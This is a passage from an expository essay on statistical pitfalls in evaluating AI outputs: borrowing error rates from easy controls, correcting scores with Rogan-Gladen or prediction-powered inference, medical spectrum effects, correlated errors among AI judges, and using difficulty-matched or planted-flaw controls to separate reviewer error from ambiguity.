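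The problem persisted on the mathematics questions, where the judges were better. The two models were almost equally accurate there, with a true difference of +0.003. With Mistral Large as the judge, using Qwen's error rates for both models gave an estimated difference of −0.089, with a 95% interval of −0.156 to −0.030, which excludes zero. The judge's *J* didn't differ clearly between the models, so an evaluator who checked for a difference in *J* might have thought it safe to use one model's error rates for both.

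Using each model's own error rates removed the confident mistake in biology, but the resulting estimate of −0.002 was practically useless. Its interval ran from −0.635 to +0.528 because the correction divided by a *J* close to zero.

Fiedler's evaluator transfers error rates from one model's outputs to another's, while the company transfers them from easy items to hard ones. The algebra is the same. Fiedler derives the error that borrowing introduces into a score once the samples are large. If Δsensitivity and Δspecificity are the judge's values on the outputs being scored minus the borrowed values, it is

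error = [*G* × Δsensitivity − (1 − *G*) × Δspecificity] / *J*(borrowed).

In the company's case, both differences are 0.735 − 0.97 = −0.235, so the error is (−0.2115 + 0.0235) / 0.94 = −0.20, which is the fall from 90% to 70%.

Differences in difficulty can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a second agent's outputs are 80% good and as easy to judge as the controls. The judge accepts 78.2% of them, and the correction rightly gives 80%. The first agent's outputs are 90% good but harder to judge, so its corrected score is only 70%, and the company picks the worse agent. This could happen if the better agent writes longer and more technical reports.

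### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to correct scores, *prediction-powered inference*, doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. As Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe it, people label a random sample of the outputs and the AI judge gives verdicts on all of them. If 1 stands for "good" or "accept" and 0 for "bad" or "reject", the estimate is

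*G* = *A* − average of (judge's verdict − true label) in the labelled sample.

In the company's case, experts would find that 90% of a large random sample of hard outputs are good, while the judge accepts 68.8%. The average difference between the judge's verdicts and the experts' is −21.2 percentage points, and subtracting it from the judge's score gives 90%.

This requires no assumption about what influences the judge, because features that may mislead her, such as a report's length or subtle mistakes, are about as common in the random sample as in the other outputs. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that whether an output gets a human label does not depend on its quality or the judge's verdict.

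Easy controls can't replace the random sample. If the company used controls that are half good and half bad, the judge's 3% of false acceptances and 3% of false rejections would cancel out, so the average difference would be zero and the score would stay at 68.8%.

Subtracting a judge's average error on other items can give a wrong result even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues' judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, accepts 45% of a set in which 25% of outputs are good, which is 20 points too many. On a set that is half good, the judge accepts 60%. Subtracting 20 points gives 40%, while the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct 50%. Rogan-Gladen therefore needs one condition fewer when the labels come from other items, because the share of good outputs may differ between the two sets.

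With labels from the right items, prediction-powered inference is usually more precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimate. Chen and colleagues prove that its variance is smaller in large samples. They also analyse a refined version, PPI++, which gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

For the company, suppose experts label 100 random hard outputs and the judge gives verdicts on another 1,000. The large-sample formulas give these approximate margins of error, meaning half the width of a 95% interval:

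| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 19 percentage points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10 points |
| The experts' 100 labels alone | 5.9 points |
| PPI++ | 5.6 points |

Rogan-Gladen does worst mainly because it divides by a *J* of 0.47, which roughly doubles the effect of chance errors in the acceptance rate, sensitivity and specificity. But the judge adds little under any method, since its 1,000 verdicts reduce the margin by only 0.3 points compared with ignoring the judge.

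The judge would have to be considerably more accurate for a Rogan-Gladen correction to be worthwhile. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs has to be right at least 85% of the time before the corrected score can be more precise than the human labels alone, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the formula's condition, but GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

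In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ with human labels for both models at least got the sign of the difference right. With Mistral Large as the judge, it estimated the difference at +0.149, but the interval of +0.059 to +0.237 excluded the true value of +0.048. Fiedler advises treating every estimate with caution when *J* is this low. He also shows that adapting PPI++ to use another model's labels, with its weighting adjusted to keep the estimate unbiased, turns the formula into Rogan-Gladen. PPI++ with such labels therefore still depends on the invariance premise.

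### The spectrum effect in medical tests

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades. According to *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, Ledley and Lusted held that a test's sensitivity and specificity depend on the disease but not on the population. This is the invariance premise, applied to patients instead of AI outputs. The premise fails in medicine because most tests divide a continuous trait into "positive" and "negative", and patients differ in how severe their disease is.

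In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that studies of a diagnostic test can misrepresent how well it works in practice if they include too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Researchers now call the variation in a test's performance between groups of people the *spectrum effect*. Sensitivity varies with the severity of the disease, and *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* notes that specificity varies with the other illnesses of people without the disease. For a judge of AI outputs, sensitivity could similarly depend on how unusual the good outputs look, and specificity on how subtle the faults in the bad outputs are.

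In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain why a test's error rate can vary between groups. Suppose people have diabetes if their true blood glucose is above a certain cut-off, and a test measures glucose with some error. The test will rarely misclassify people far above or below the cut-off, but it will often misclassify people close to it. Its error rate therefore depends on what share of the group is close to the cut-off.

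Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated groups in which 20% of people had the disease. When everyone's values followed a single bell curve, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. When the values formed two well-separated clusters, sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%. A study that takes its patients from a hospital and its healthy controls from the community can resemble the two clusters, as can a set of control items made up of empty files and flawless reports.

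They also give a hypothetical example of a doctor using a test for bacterial infections. In a study of 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. In the general population, it has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have an infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the study's figures and 50% by the general population's.

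The simulations also limit Lee and colleagues' argument that a change in the share of good outputs does no harm. When Usher-Smith and colleagues made the disease rarer by lowering everyone's values, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, because more of the remaining cases were near the cut-off. An agent that improves may likewise stop making obvious mistakes first. Its bad outputs would then be fewer but harder to catch, so the judge's old specificity (the share of bad outputs it caught) would be too high.

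Real tests show such patterns too. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a statistically significant association between how common the disease was and the test's sensitivity or specificity. In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) analysed cervical smear tests from 1,781 women and found that the test's sensitivity or specificity varied with the woman's age, the study setting and the result of a test for human papillomavirus.

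Other researchers have estimated how much flaws in study design inflate measured accuracy. They use the diagnostic odds ratio, which for a judge would be the odds of accepting a good output divided by the odds of accepting a bad one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a *relative* diagnostic odds ratio compares studies with a certain flaw to studies without it, and that a value above 1 means the flaw makes the test look more accurate.

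Lijmer and colleagues (1999) estimated a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 3.0, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 4.5, for studies that compared known patients with a separate group of controls. Rutjes and colleagues (2006) estimated 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy people, but their interval, from 0.6 to 37.3, is compatible with either no effect or a very large one.

If a judge is right on 73.5% of both good and bad hard outputs, a ratio of 3.0 would put its accuracy on the controls at about 83%, and a ratio of 4.9 at about 86%. The rise to 97% in the company's example corresponds to a ratio of about 136, much larger than the typical effect in medicine but in line with results for AI judges. If Qwen3-32B's errors on VerifyBench were equally common on right and wrong responses, the gap between the standard and hard sets would correspond to a ratio of about 80, although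 Yan and colleagues selected the hard items in a way that exaggerates the gap.

Clear-cut groups don't always make a test look better. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* pooled studies of AI systems that detect dying bone tissue in the hip. Sensitivity was 0.89 and specificity 0.93 in the eight studies with healthy controls. Both were higher, at 0.95 and 0.96, in the four studies whose controls had other diseases. These were different studies of different systems, so something other than the controls may explain the gap.

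*Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found that excluding four studies whose control groups were people not suspected of having the disease made no material difference. However, the interval for sensitivity in the remaining five studies was 0.59 to 0.92, which is too wide to rule out a large effect. Because results vary this much, an evaluator can't correct a control error rate by applying a standard discount.

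### Known-truth controls in an audit of image labels

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used controls to correct a human annotator's verdicts on hard items. Guo wanted to know how many images in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an AI classifier had failed to recognise, have a wrong official label. About half the images come from ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. The rest come from other collections, mainly of sketches and of photographs of household objects.

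One volunteer checked 200 images from these other collections without seeing any AI verdicts. The volunteer reached a decision on 143 of them and found that 41% of those had a wrong label. The images were mixed with 30 controls from ImageNet, half with right labels and half with wrong ones. The volunteer caught 10 of the 15 wrong labels, missed four and left one undecided, and rejected none of the 15 right labels.

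Guo therefore assumed that the volunteer misses 29% of wrong labels and never rejects a right one. Under that assumption, the Rogan-Gladen correction reduces to dividing 41% by 0.71, the share of wrong labels the volunteer catches, which gives about 57%. The 95% interval is wide, from 40% to 90%, mostly because there were so few controls.

The controls were easier to decide than the images they were used to correct. Two teams had independently relabelled ImageNet, and Guo chose controls where both agreed on whether the original label was right. The teams agree on 86% of all ImageNet images, so this rule excludes many of the disputed ones. The volunteer was undecided on one of the 30 controls, compared with 57 of the 200 other images. The controls weren't trivial, though. Half involved narrow categories that are easy to confuse, and missing four out of 14 is a high error rate for controls.

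The 57% could be too low or too high. If the volunteer missed half of the wrong labels among the sketches and household objects, the corrected figure would be 82%. If the volunteer missed 29% of the wrong labels there but also rejected 20% of the right ones, it would go back to about 41%. The volunteer rejected no right labels among the 15 controls, but that is compatible with a true rejection rate of 20%, even before allowing for the harder images.

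Guo could test borrowed error rates more directly with AI judges. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol checked the labels, and Guo counted a label as wrong if both rejected it. For the images that came from ImageNet, the relabelling provides the truth, and 32.4% of the labels in the sample were wrong. The two judges together rejected about 17%. Guo then corrected this figure with error rates from three other sets of ImageNet images:

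| Source of the error rates | Wrong labels caught | Right labels rejected | Corrected estimate (truth: 32.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 47% | 3% | 32.4% |
| Images that eight classifiers all got wrong | 66% | 14% | 5.8% |
| Images chosen by a rule like ImageNet-Hard's | 72% | 8% | 14.1% |

The share of right labels rejected can be calculated from the precision and recall that Guo reports. Two of the three corrections, both using error rates from images that were hard for AI classifiers, gave worse estimates than the uncorrected 17%. Error rates differed from the benchmark's even when the images were chosen by nearly the same rule. One possible reason is that 2,280 images with debatable labels were later removed from ImageNet-Hard, which may have left wrong labels that are harder to spot.

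The error rates borrowed from the random images gave the right answer because two mistakes happened to cancel. On the images Guo was correcting, the judges caught only 40% of the wrong labels and rejected about 6% of the right ones. The borrowed rates overstated the first figure, which lowered the estimate, and understated the second, which raised it.

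## Why subtracting the control error rate can mistake error for ambiguity

The company in the running example still has to explain why its two reviewers disagree on 39% of the hard cases. It could use *baseline subtraction*, which means calculating how much disagreement the control error rate would produce, subtracting that from 39% and attributing the rest to ambiguous requests. Like the score corrections in the previous section, this method applies an error rate from one set of items to another, but the company would use the result to decide whether to rewrite its requests.

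The conclusion follows if four premises hold:

- The reviewers err at some rate *e* on the controls.
- They err at the same rate on the hard items.
- Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one reviewer doesn't make a mistake by the other on the same item any more or less likely.
- Disagreement comes only from error or ambiguity.

Two reviewers disagree about an unambiguous item when exactly one of them is wrong. The chance that the first is wrong and the second is right is *e*(1 − *e*), and the reverse is equally likely, so they disagree on a share 2*e*(1 − *e*) of these items. If *e* is 3.1%, they disagree on 6.0% of them. Subtracting this from 39% leaves 33 percentage points, so the company would conclude that most of the disagreement comes from its wording.

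But the stronger judge in the earlier example, who errs on 3.1% of the controls, errs on 26.5% of the hard items. Two independent judges like her would disagree on 2 × 0.265 × 0.735 = 39.0% of the hard items, even if each item had a single right verdict. Baseline subtraction would count 33 points of error as ambiguity. The company would then rewrite requests that were already clear, and its reviewers would still disagree just as often.

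### Several explanations for the same 39%

Now suppose that a share *A* of the hard items is ambiguous, and that each reviewer is equally likely to accept or reject these. The reviewers then disagree on half of the ambiguous items, and their overall disagreement is

(1 − *A*) × 2*e*(1 − *e*) + *A*/2.

This equals 39% if no items are ambiguous and the reviewers err on 26.5% of them. It also equals 39% if 75% of the items are ambiguous and the reviewers err on only 3.1% of the rest. There are many combinations in between:

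| Error rate on unambiguous hard items | Share of hard items that are ambiguous | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 75% | 39% |
| 10% | 65% | 39% |
| 15% | 55% | 39% |
| 20% | 39% | 39% |
| 26.5% | 0% | 39% |

With an error rate of 3.1%, a clear item has a 6% chance of causing disagreement, and an ambiguous item has a 50% chance. Each ambiguous item therefore adds 44 points to the chance of disagreement, so 75% of the items must be ambiguous to raise the overall disagreement rate by 33 points.

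The even split is an assumption too. Suppose instead that every hard item is ambiguous, the reviewers never make a mistake, and each reviewer has an independent 26.5% chance of choosing the less common reading. They would again disagree on 39% of the items. A less common reading and an error look the same in a table of verdicts, so a 39% disagreement rate is compatible with any share of ambiguous items, from none to all.

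Adding more reviewers wouldn't solve this by itself. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a similar result for annotators who must choose the better of two AI responses, when the data don't show who cast which vote. The same even split can arise if everyone chooses at random, if half the annotators firmly prefer one response and half the other, or if nobody has a preference and the form makes them pick one. Even if 70% of annotators choose the first response, as many as 60% may have had no preference.

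For any two such situations, a statistical test that uses only these votes will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. The proof assumes that annotators with no preference pick either option with equal probability, and Saravanan and colleagues note that the votes would be even less informative otherwise. Their annotators express preferences, which can't be right or wrong, but the company has the same problem because reviewers who are guessing and reviewers who read a request differently can produce identical votes.

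### Whether hard items have the same error rate

The company can measure the error rate on its controls directly, but only roughly if it has few of them. If each reviewer gets 3 of 100 controls wrong, their true error rates could be from 0.6% to 8.5%. They would disagree on between 1% and 16% of unambiguous items, and subtracting that would leave between 23 and 38 percentage points of disagreement.

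Applying this error rate to the hard items is reasonable when most errors are slips, since a reviewer can press the wrong key on a long report as easily as on an empty file. The error rate may also stay the same for items that are hard to agree on but easy to check, such as a memo that an agent had to "make short".

The premise can fail badly when hard items require more skill. Given their error rates on VerifyBench, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B would disagree on about 9% of the standard items and 35% of the hard ones if their errors were independent. Subtraction would attribute the 26-point difference to ambiguity, although people had settled on a right verdict for every response. A few of those verdicts may be debatable, but subtraction would give the same result even if none were.

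Researchers have used more careful versions of subtraction. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) wanted to know what share of people would agree with AI systems that classify things like toxic comments. They define a person's *primary label* as the one they would give most often if asked the same question many times. Some datasets include repeated questions as an attention check, and the researchers use these to estimate how often a person's label differs from their primary label. They remove this inconsistency and treat what remains as stable opinion.

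This method suits questions about toxicity, where someone who consistently finds a comment harmless is usually expressing an opinion, not making a mistake. AI models had scored up to 0.95 on toxicity by a common measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect. Using the method, Gordon and colleagues found that even a perfect predictor of the combined labels would score only 0.73 against people's individual opinions. The method changed scores very little on tasks where people mostly agree, such as recognising objects in images.

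But consistent verdicts can still be wrong. A reviewer who doesn't know that a proof mustn't divide by zero will always accept one that does, and this method would count her verdict as a stable opinion. Zhang and Martinez's AI judges likewise repeated most of their errors. So on hard items with right answers, subtracting inconsistency removes slips, but the remainder still includes many errors that come from a lack of ability.

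Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, gives a good reason to subtract some estimate of error, because raw disagreement mixes ambiguity with error and treating all of it as ambiguity overstates how ambiguous the texts are. Inoshita estimated the lowest error rate any AI system could achieve when predicting which emotion people will see in a text. With seven emotion categories, removing annotators' noise reduced the lowest of the estimates from 25.8% to 19.7%.

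Inoshita's model estimates one error rate per annotator for all texts, using the labels instead of controls. If an annotator recognises plain anger but often misreads sarcasm, the model would assign the same error rate to both, so some of the misreadings would stay in the remainder. This matters less for predicting people's labels, which is Inoshita's aim, than for measuring how ambiguous the texts are.

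### Mistakes that judges share

The formula 2*e*(1 − *e*) works only if the judges err independently. As Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, point out, two AI models can disagree on anything from none of the items to twice their error rate. They never disagree if they always make the same mistakes, and they disagree most if they never err on the same item. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, two judges with the same error rate disagree on

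2*e*(1 − *e*)(1 − ρ)

of the unambiguous items. The next table applies this to two judges who each err on 26.5% of the hard items, none of which is ambiguous. The last column shows how many points baseline subtraction would attribute to ambiguity.

| Relation between the judges' errors | Disagreement | After subtracting 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same item | 53% | 47 points |
| Independent | 39% | 33 points |
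| Correlation of 0.21 | 31% | 25 points |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 17% | 11 points |
| Always on the same items | 0% | −6 points |

Independence is a reasonable assumption for slips, because two people who work separately will rarely press the wrong key on the same item. It is much less reasonable for errors of ability, since two reviewers who learned the same outdated tax rule will make the same mistake whenever the rule applies.

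Errors can be correlated even if the judges share no false beliefs, because some items are harder than others. Suppose both reviewers err on 5% of one half of the hard items and 48% of the other half. Their average error rate is still 26.5%, but they disagree on about 30% of the items instead of 39%.

Shared mistakes can also hide a high error rate. Suppose two reviewers both get the same 23.5% of the hard items wrong, and each gets another 3% wrong alone, so each is wrong on 26.5%. They disagree on 6% of the hard items, which is the rate the company would expect from the controls. Subtracting that baseline leaves zero, so the company would think that its requests are clear and its reviewers reliable, even though the reviewers agree on the wrong verdict for almost a quarter of the hard items.

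This example requires a correlation of about 0.85. Two runs of the same AI judge can reach that level, since Zhang and Martinez found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 across runs on standard items. An evaluator who treats two runs as two reviewers could therefore see very little disagreement on items the judge gets wrong.

Different AI judges also share many mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference verdicts. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

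Two judges who each err on 8% of items, with a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, disagree on about 6.5% of items. An evaluator who assumed their errors were independent would infer from this disagreement that each judge errs on only about 3%.

Differences in item difficulty don't seem to explain most of the correlation between the more capable judges. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each item was for the open-weight judges, the average correlation stayed at about 0.47 on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. However, different items may be hard for the more capable judges, so the adjustment could miss part of the effect of difficulty.

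Wrong reference verdicts could explain some of it. If the reference for a pair is wrong, accurate judges will all reject it and appear to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues tested this by reversing up to 10% of the references at random, which raised the ten open-weight judges' correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But those judges already erred on more than a third of the pairs. When judges seem to err on only 8%, a few wrong references can cause a large share of their apparent errors.

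Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models whether one sentence in a pair supports the other, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Their majority vote was also much less accurate than that of independent judges would have been, and differences in item difficulty explained only about 7% of this gap, or 13.5% with a finer measure of difficulty.

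Kohli counted the majority answer among 100 people as correct, and drew a third of the items from those people disagreed on most. Some of the 51 items may therefore be ambiguous, and all nine models may have chosen a defensible reading that fewer people chose. If so, the models' agreement conceals ambiguity in the items rather than errors by the models.

The same problem arises with human annotators. Chew and colleagues use the claim "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression", officially labelled false, to illustrate a mistake that annotators share. They also say the claim is ambiguous and has more than one justifiable interpretation. If "unverifiable" is a justifiable answer, two annotators who both choose it haven't made a mistake, and their agreement isn't evidence that the instructions are unclear.

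With accept-or-reject verdicts, two judges who are both wrong always agree, whatever their reasons. Multiple-choice questions give better evidence of shared beliefs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 AI models on questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for which company made them.

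*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure, with models that failed a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Such shared beliefs affect AI judges. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. If both models gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked it as right. Judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

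If the company's reviewers do disagree on 39% of the hard cases, error can explain less of that disagreement when they tend to make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, two judges with equal error rates can disagree on at most 22% of unambiguous items, however often they err, so at least 17 percentage points would have to come from something else. Error can explain more of the disagreement when reviewers lean in opposite directions. If a lenient reviewer errs only by accepting bad outputs and a strict one only by rejecting good outputs, they never err on the same item, so error rates of 19.5% each are enough to produce 39% disagreement.

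### Taste and other sources of disagreement

Many researchers reject the idea that disagreement is mostly error. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018), a set of measures for crowdsourced labels, treats disagreement as a possible sign of an unclear item or a badly designed set of labels. It accounts for item quality when it scores workers, so that careful people don't get low scores for disagreeing about an unclear sentence, which is fairer than counting every unusual label as a mistake. But people also disagree about clear items that many of them get wrong, so disagreement alone can make a hard but clear item look unclear.

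The best evidence for attributing disagreement to something other than error comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*. They studied two collections of AI responses that people had compared or rated. In MultiPref, where four people compared each pair of responses, people's preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs. In HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each response, this happened on 24%. The researchers examined a sample of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair:

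| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement reflects individual preferences and not annotators' mistakes. This is plausible when the question is which response people prefer, but reviewers who check whether a report's totals are correct have much less room for taste. The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement from the prompts and responses, and their classifications agreed only moderately with one another. If someone clicked the wrong button on a pair that also differed in length, they could easily have attributed the disagreement to length.

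Disagreements over length count as ambiguity because a word limit would settle them, but clearer instructions don't always resolve disagreements. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement. People can accept the same definition and still disagree about which comments it covers.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators. The task group includes interface design, which can cause disagreement that comes from neither a judge's lack of ability nor an ambiguous request. For example, if a review page cuts off the last column of a spreadsheet, one reviewer might reject the work as incomplete while another downloads the file and accepts it. The company would gain nothing by rewriting the request, because the problem is in the page.

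In *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues use people's reasons for their labels to separate errors from legitimate variation. A label is an error if the reason for it is invalid, and different labels are legitimate if each has a valid reason. Two reviewers could reject the same memo, one because it seems too long for a busy manager and the other because she misread its word count. A count of verdicts can't separate the judgment from the error, because it doesn't include the reviewers' reasons.

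### When subtraction gives the right answer

Baseline subtraction works when the hard items differ from the controls only in their ambiguity. Suppose the company's controls are memos with a stated word limit, and the hard items are similar memos that an agent had to "make short". Reviewers do the same work on both. If each reviewer errs independently on 3.1% of either kind, two reviewers will disagree on about 6% because of errors alone. If they disagree on 39% of the memos without a limit, the vague wording adds the other 33 points.

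Subtraction can also give an upper limit on how much disagreement comes from ambiguity and other sources besides error. If the reviewers err independently, and their error rate on the hard items is between 3.1% and 50%, errors alone would produce at least 6% disagreement, so the other sources can have added at most 33 points. The true figure could be zero, so this limit doesn't show that rewriting the requests would help. The limit also no longer holds if the reviewers share many of their mistakes.

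### What a 32% rejection rate can contain

METR's study of code changes, described earlier, raises a similar question about what a control result measures. Four maintainers from three software projects reviewed 296 changes by AI agents and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. To account for noise in the maintainers' decisions, METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, the rate for the human changes.

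Some such adjustment is reasonable, because without it the comparison would hold agents to a standard that many accepted human changes don't meet. The adjustment also makes METR's main finding more cautious. Automated tests passed more of the agents' changes than the maintainers did, by an average of 35 percentage points before the adjustment and 24 after it.

The human changes are much better controls than an empty file because they solve a random half of the problems the agents worked on. Reviewing them takes effort and skill, so the maintainers' error rate on them is more likely to carry over to the agents' work.

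But the 32% of human changes that the maintainers rejected may include more than mistakes. METR attributes some of the rejections to subjectivity. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as nearly acceptable, so at least 17 of the 32 percentage points must be rejections of changes that came close. Any rejections based on style would count as ambiguity if the projects' rules don't settle the matter.

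The maintainers may have made mistakes because they lacked the automatic checks they normally use, although they knew the changes had passed tests. Some rejections may also have been correct, because the problems were old and a change that met a project's standards years ago may not meet them now.

Another cause could be a mismatch between a problem's description and its solution. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that accepted changes in open-source projects often result from long discussions between maintainers and contributors, so the description, the code and the tests don't always match. A maintainer who sees only the original description might reject code that made sense after the discussion.

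The 68% acceptance rate has other limitations. The maintainers could have recognised some human changes that were already part of their projects, which would make them more likely to accept these changes. The sample is also small, at 47 changes. The 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate runs from about 54% to 80%, so a raw score of 34% could be adjusted to anything from 43% to 63%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

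A raw score of 34% gives a very different estimate of the share of good changes if maintainers accept some bad AI changes, or accept good ones less often than the human changes:

| Good AI changes accepted | Bad AI changes accepted | Calculation | Estimated share of good changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0% | 0.34 / 0.68 | 50% |
| 68% | 10% | (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) | 41% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.34 / 0.50 | 68% |

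A 10% acceptance rate for all bad changes may be too pessimistic, because METR counted every AI change that failed the automated tests as a rejection, so maintainers could wrongly accept only those that passed. It is easier to imagine a lower acceptance rate for good AI changes than for human ones. An agent may solve a problem correctly in a style the project's maintainers don't like, while the human changes had already satisfied earlier maintainers.

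METR reports its adjusted scores as a percentage of the human baseline, so 50% means that maintainers accepted an agent's changes half as often as the human ones. That is true regardless of why maintainers rejected 32% of the human changes. But if some of those rejected changes really did fall short of the projects' current standards, dividing by the 68% human acceptance rate would overcorrect an estimate of how many AI changes meet those standards.

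## Ways to tell error from ambiguity on hard items

To find out how much of the 39% disagreement comes from mistakes, the company can measure its reviewers' error rate on items as hard as the disputed ones, or run an experiment in which mistakes and different readings of the requests would produce different results.

### Controls as hard as the real items

A *difficulty-matched control* is a hard item with a known correct verdict. The company could plant a subtle flaw in a report that experts had found sound, or use an old calculation whose correctness an auditor has since settled. Unlike an empty file, these controls also reveal errors that judges make because they lack ability.

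Suppose each reviewer errs on 20% of the matched controls. By the formula in the previous section, two independent reviewers would disagree on 32% of the unambiguous hard items. If they split evenly on the ambiguous ones, the share of hard items that are ambiguous is

(0.39 − 0.32) / (0.50 − 0.32) = 39%.

The easy controls had implied 75%. With the matched controls, error and ambiguity each account for about half of the disagreement.

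If both reviewers judge the same matched controls, the company can count how often they disagree instead of assuming their errors are independent. If they miss some of the same flaws and disagree on only 22% of the controls, the estimate rises to (0.39 − 0.22) / (0.50 − 0.22) = 61%. This works only if the controls contain about the same mix of good and bad outputs as the hard cases, since reviewers may make one kind of error more often than the other.

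Planted flaws alone measure only false acceptances, so the company also needs hard outputs that are known to be good. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, the researchers planted 60 conceptual defects, which misstated a rule or formula without changing any digit. Each AI judge saw the altered step and, separately, the original. A defect counted as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step and not the original, so a judge that flagged everything would have scored zero. The four judges labelled at most about a third of these defects as errors.

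The company must not use disagreement to decide which controls are hard enough. If it picked unambiguous controls on which its reviewers disagree 39% of the time, error would seem to explain all the disagreement on the hard cases, even if ambiguity caused some of it. It could instead match the controls to the hard cases on properties that don't depend on the reviewers' verdicts, such as the number of figures to check, the knowledge required and the time an expert needs. But these properties can be poor guides to difficulty, as the length of students' answers was for the AI graders described earlier.

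Controls drawn from the hard cases themselves are a closer match. The company could take a random sample of these cases and have experts settle each one, with plenty of time and full access to the accounts. Every case with a demonstrable verdict becomes a control that the reviewers have already judged. They can't have recognised these controls, because the cases were ordinary work at the time. The method mainly requires experts' time. It fails if the experts set aside the cases that are too hard even for them, because the remaining controls would then be too easy.

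### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planting flaws takes less work, but judges may find planted flaws easier to catch than natural ones. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested an automatic score used to decide whether to withhold an AI system's answers to questions about a database. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. The score withheld all the answers with the four kinds of error that fixed rules could detect, and 70–90% of those with each kind that required an AI judge. But it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the system produced on its own.

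Even the figures for planted errors overstate the score's performance, because it had already withheld 33–42% of the same answers before the researchers altered them. The 43.7% is also uncertain because an AI model decided which of the system's own answers were wrong, but the gap is large.

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, found a similar gap with AI systems that review research papers. They planted contradictions in published AI papers, and their best system caught more than 70% of those that affected a paper's main claims. On papers that had been withdrawn because of real errors, the same system found a problem similar to the stated one in 26% and an exact match in 16%. The withdrawn papers came mostly from mathematics and physics, and some of the withdrawal notices were vague, so the comparison also reflects differences in subject and scoring. In a check of 50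 planted contradictions, human raters thought that 34% didn't fit the surrounding sentences, which could have made them easier to detect.

Planted flaws can be harder to spot than natural ones. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), researchers paid contractors to insert bugs into AI-written code. People typically found these harder to spot than natural bugs from a collection of code that raters had already criticised. A natural flaw enters such a collection only after somebody notices it, so the hardest natural flaws are missing. The company would have the same problem if it made controls from the mistakes its clients had reported.

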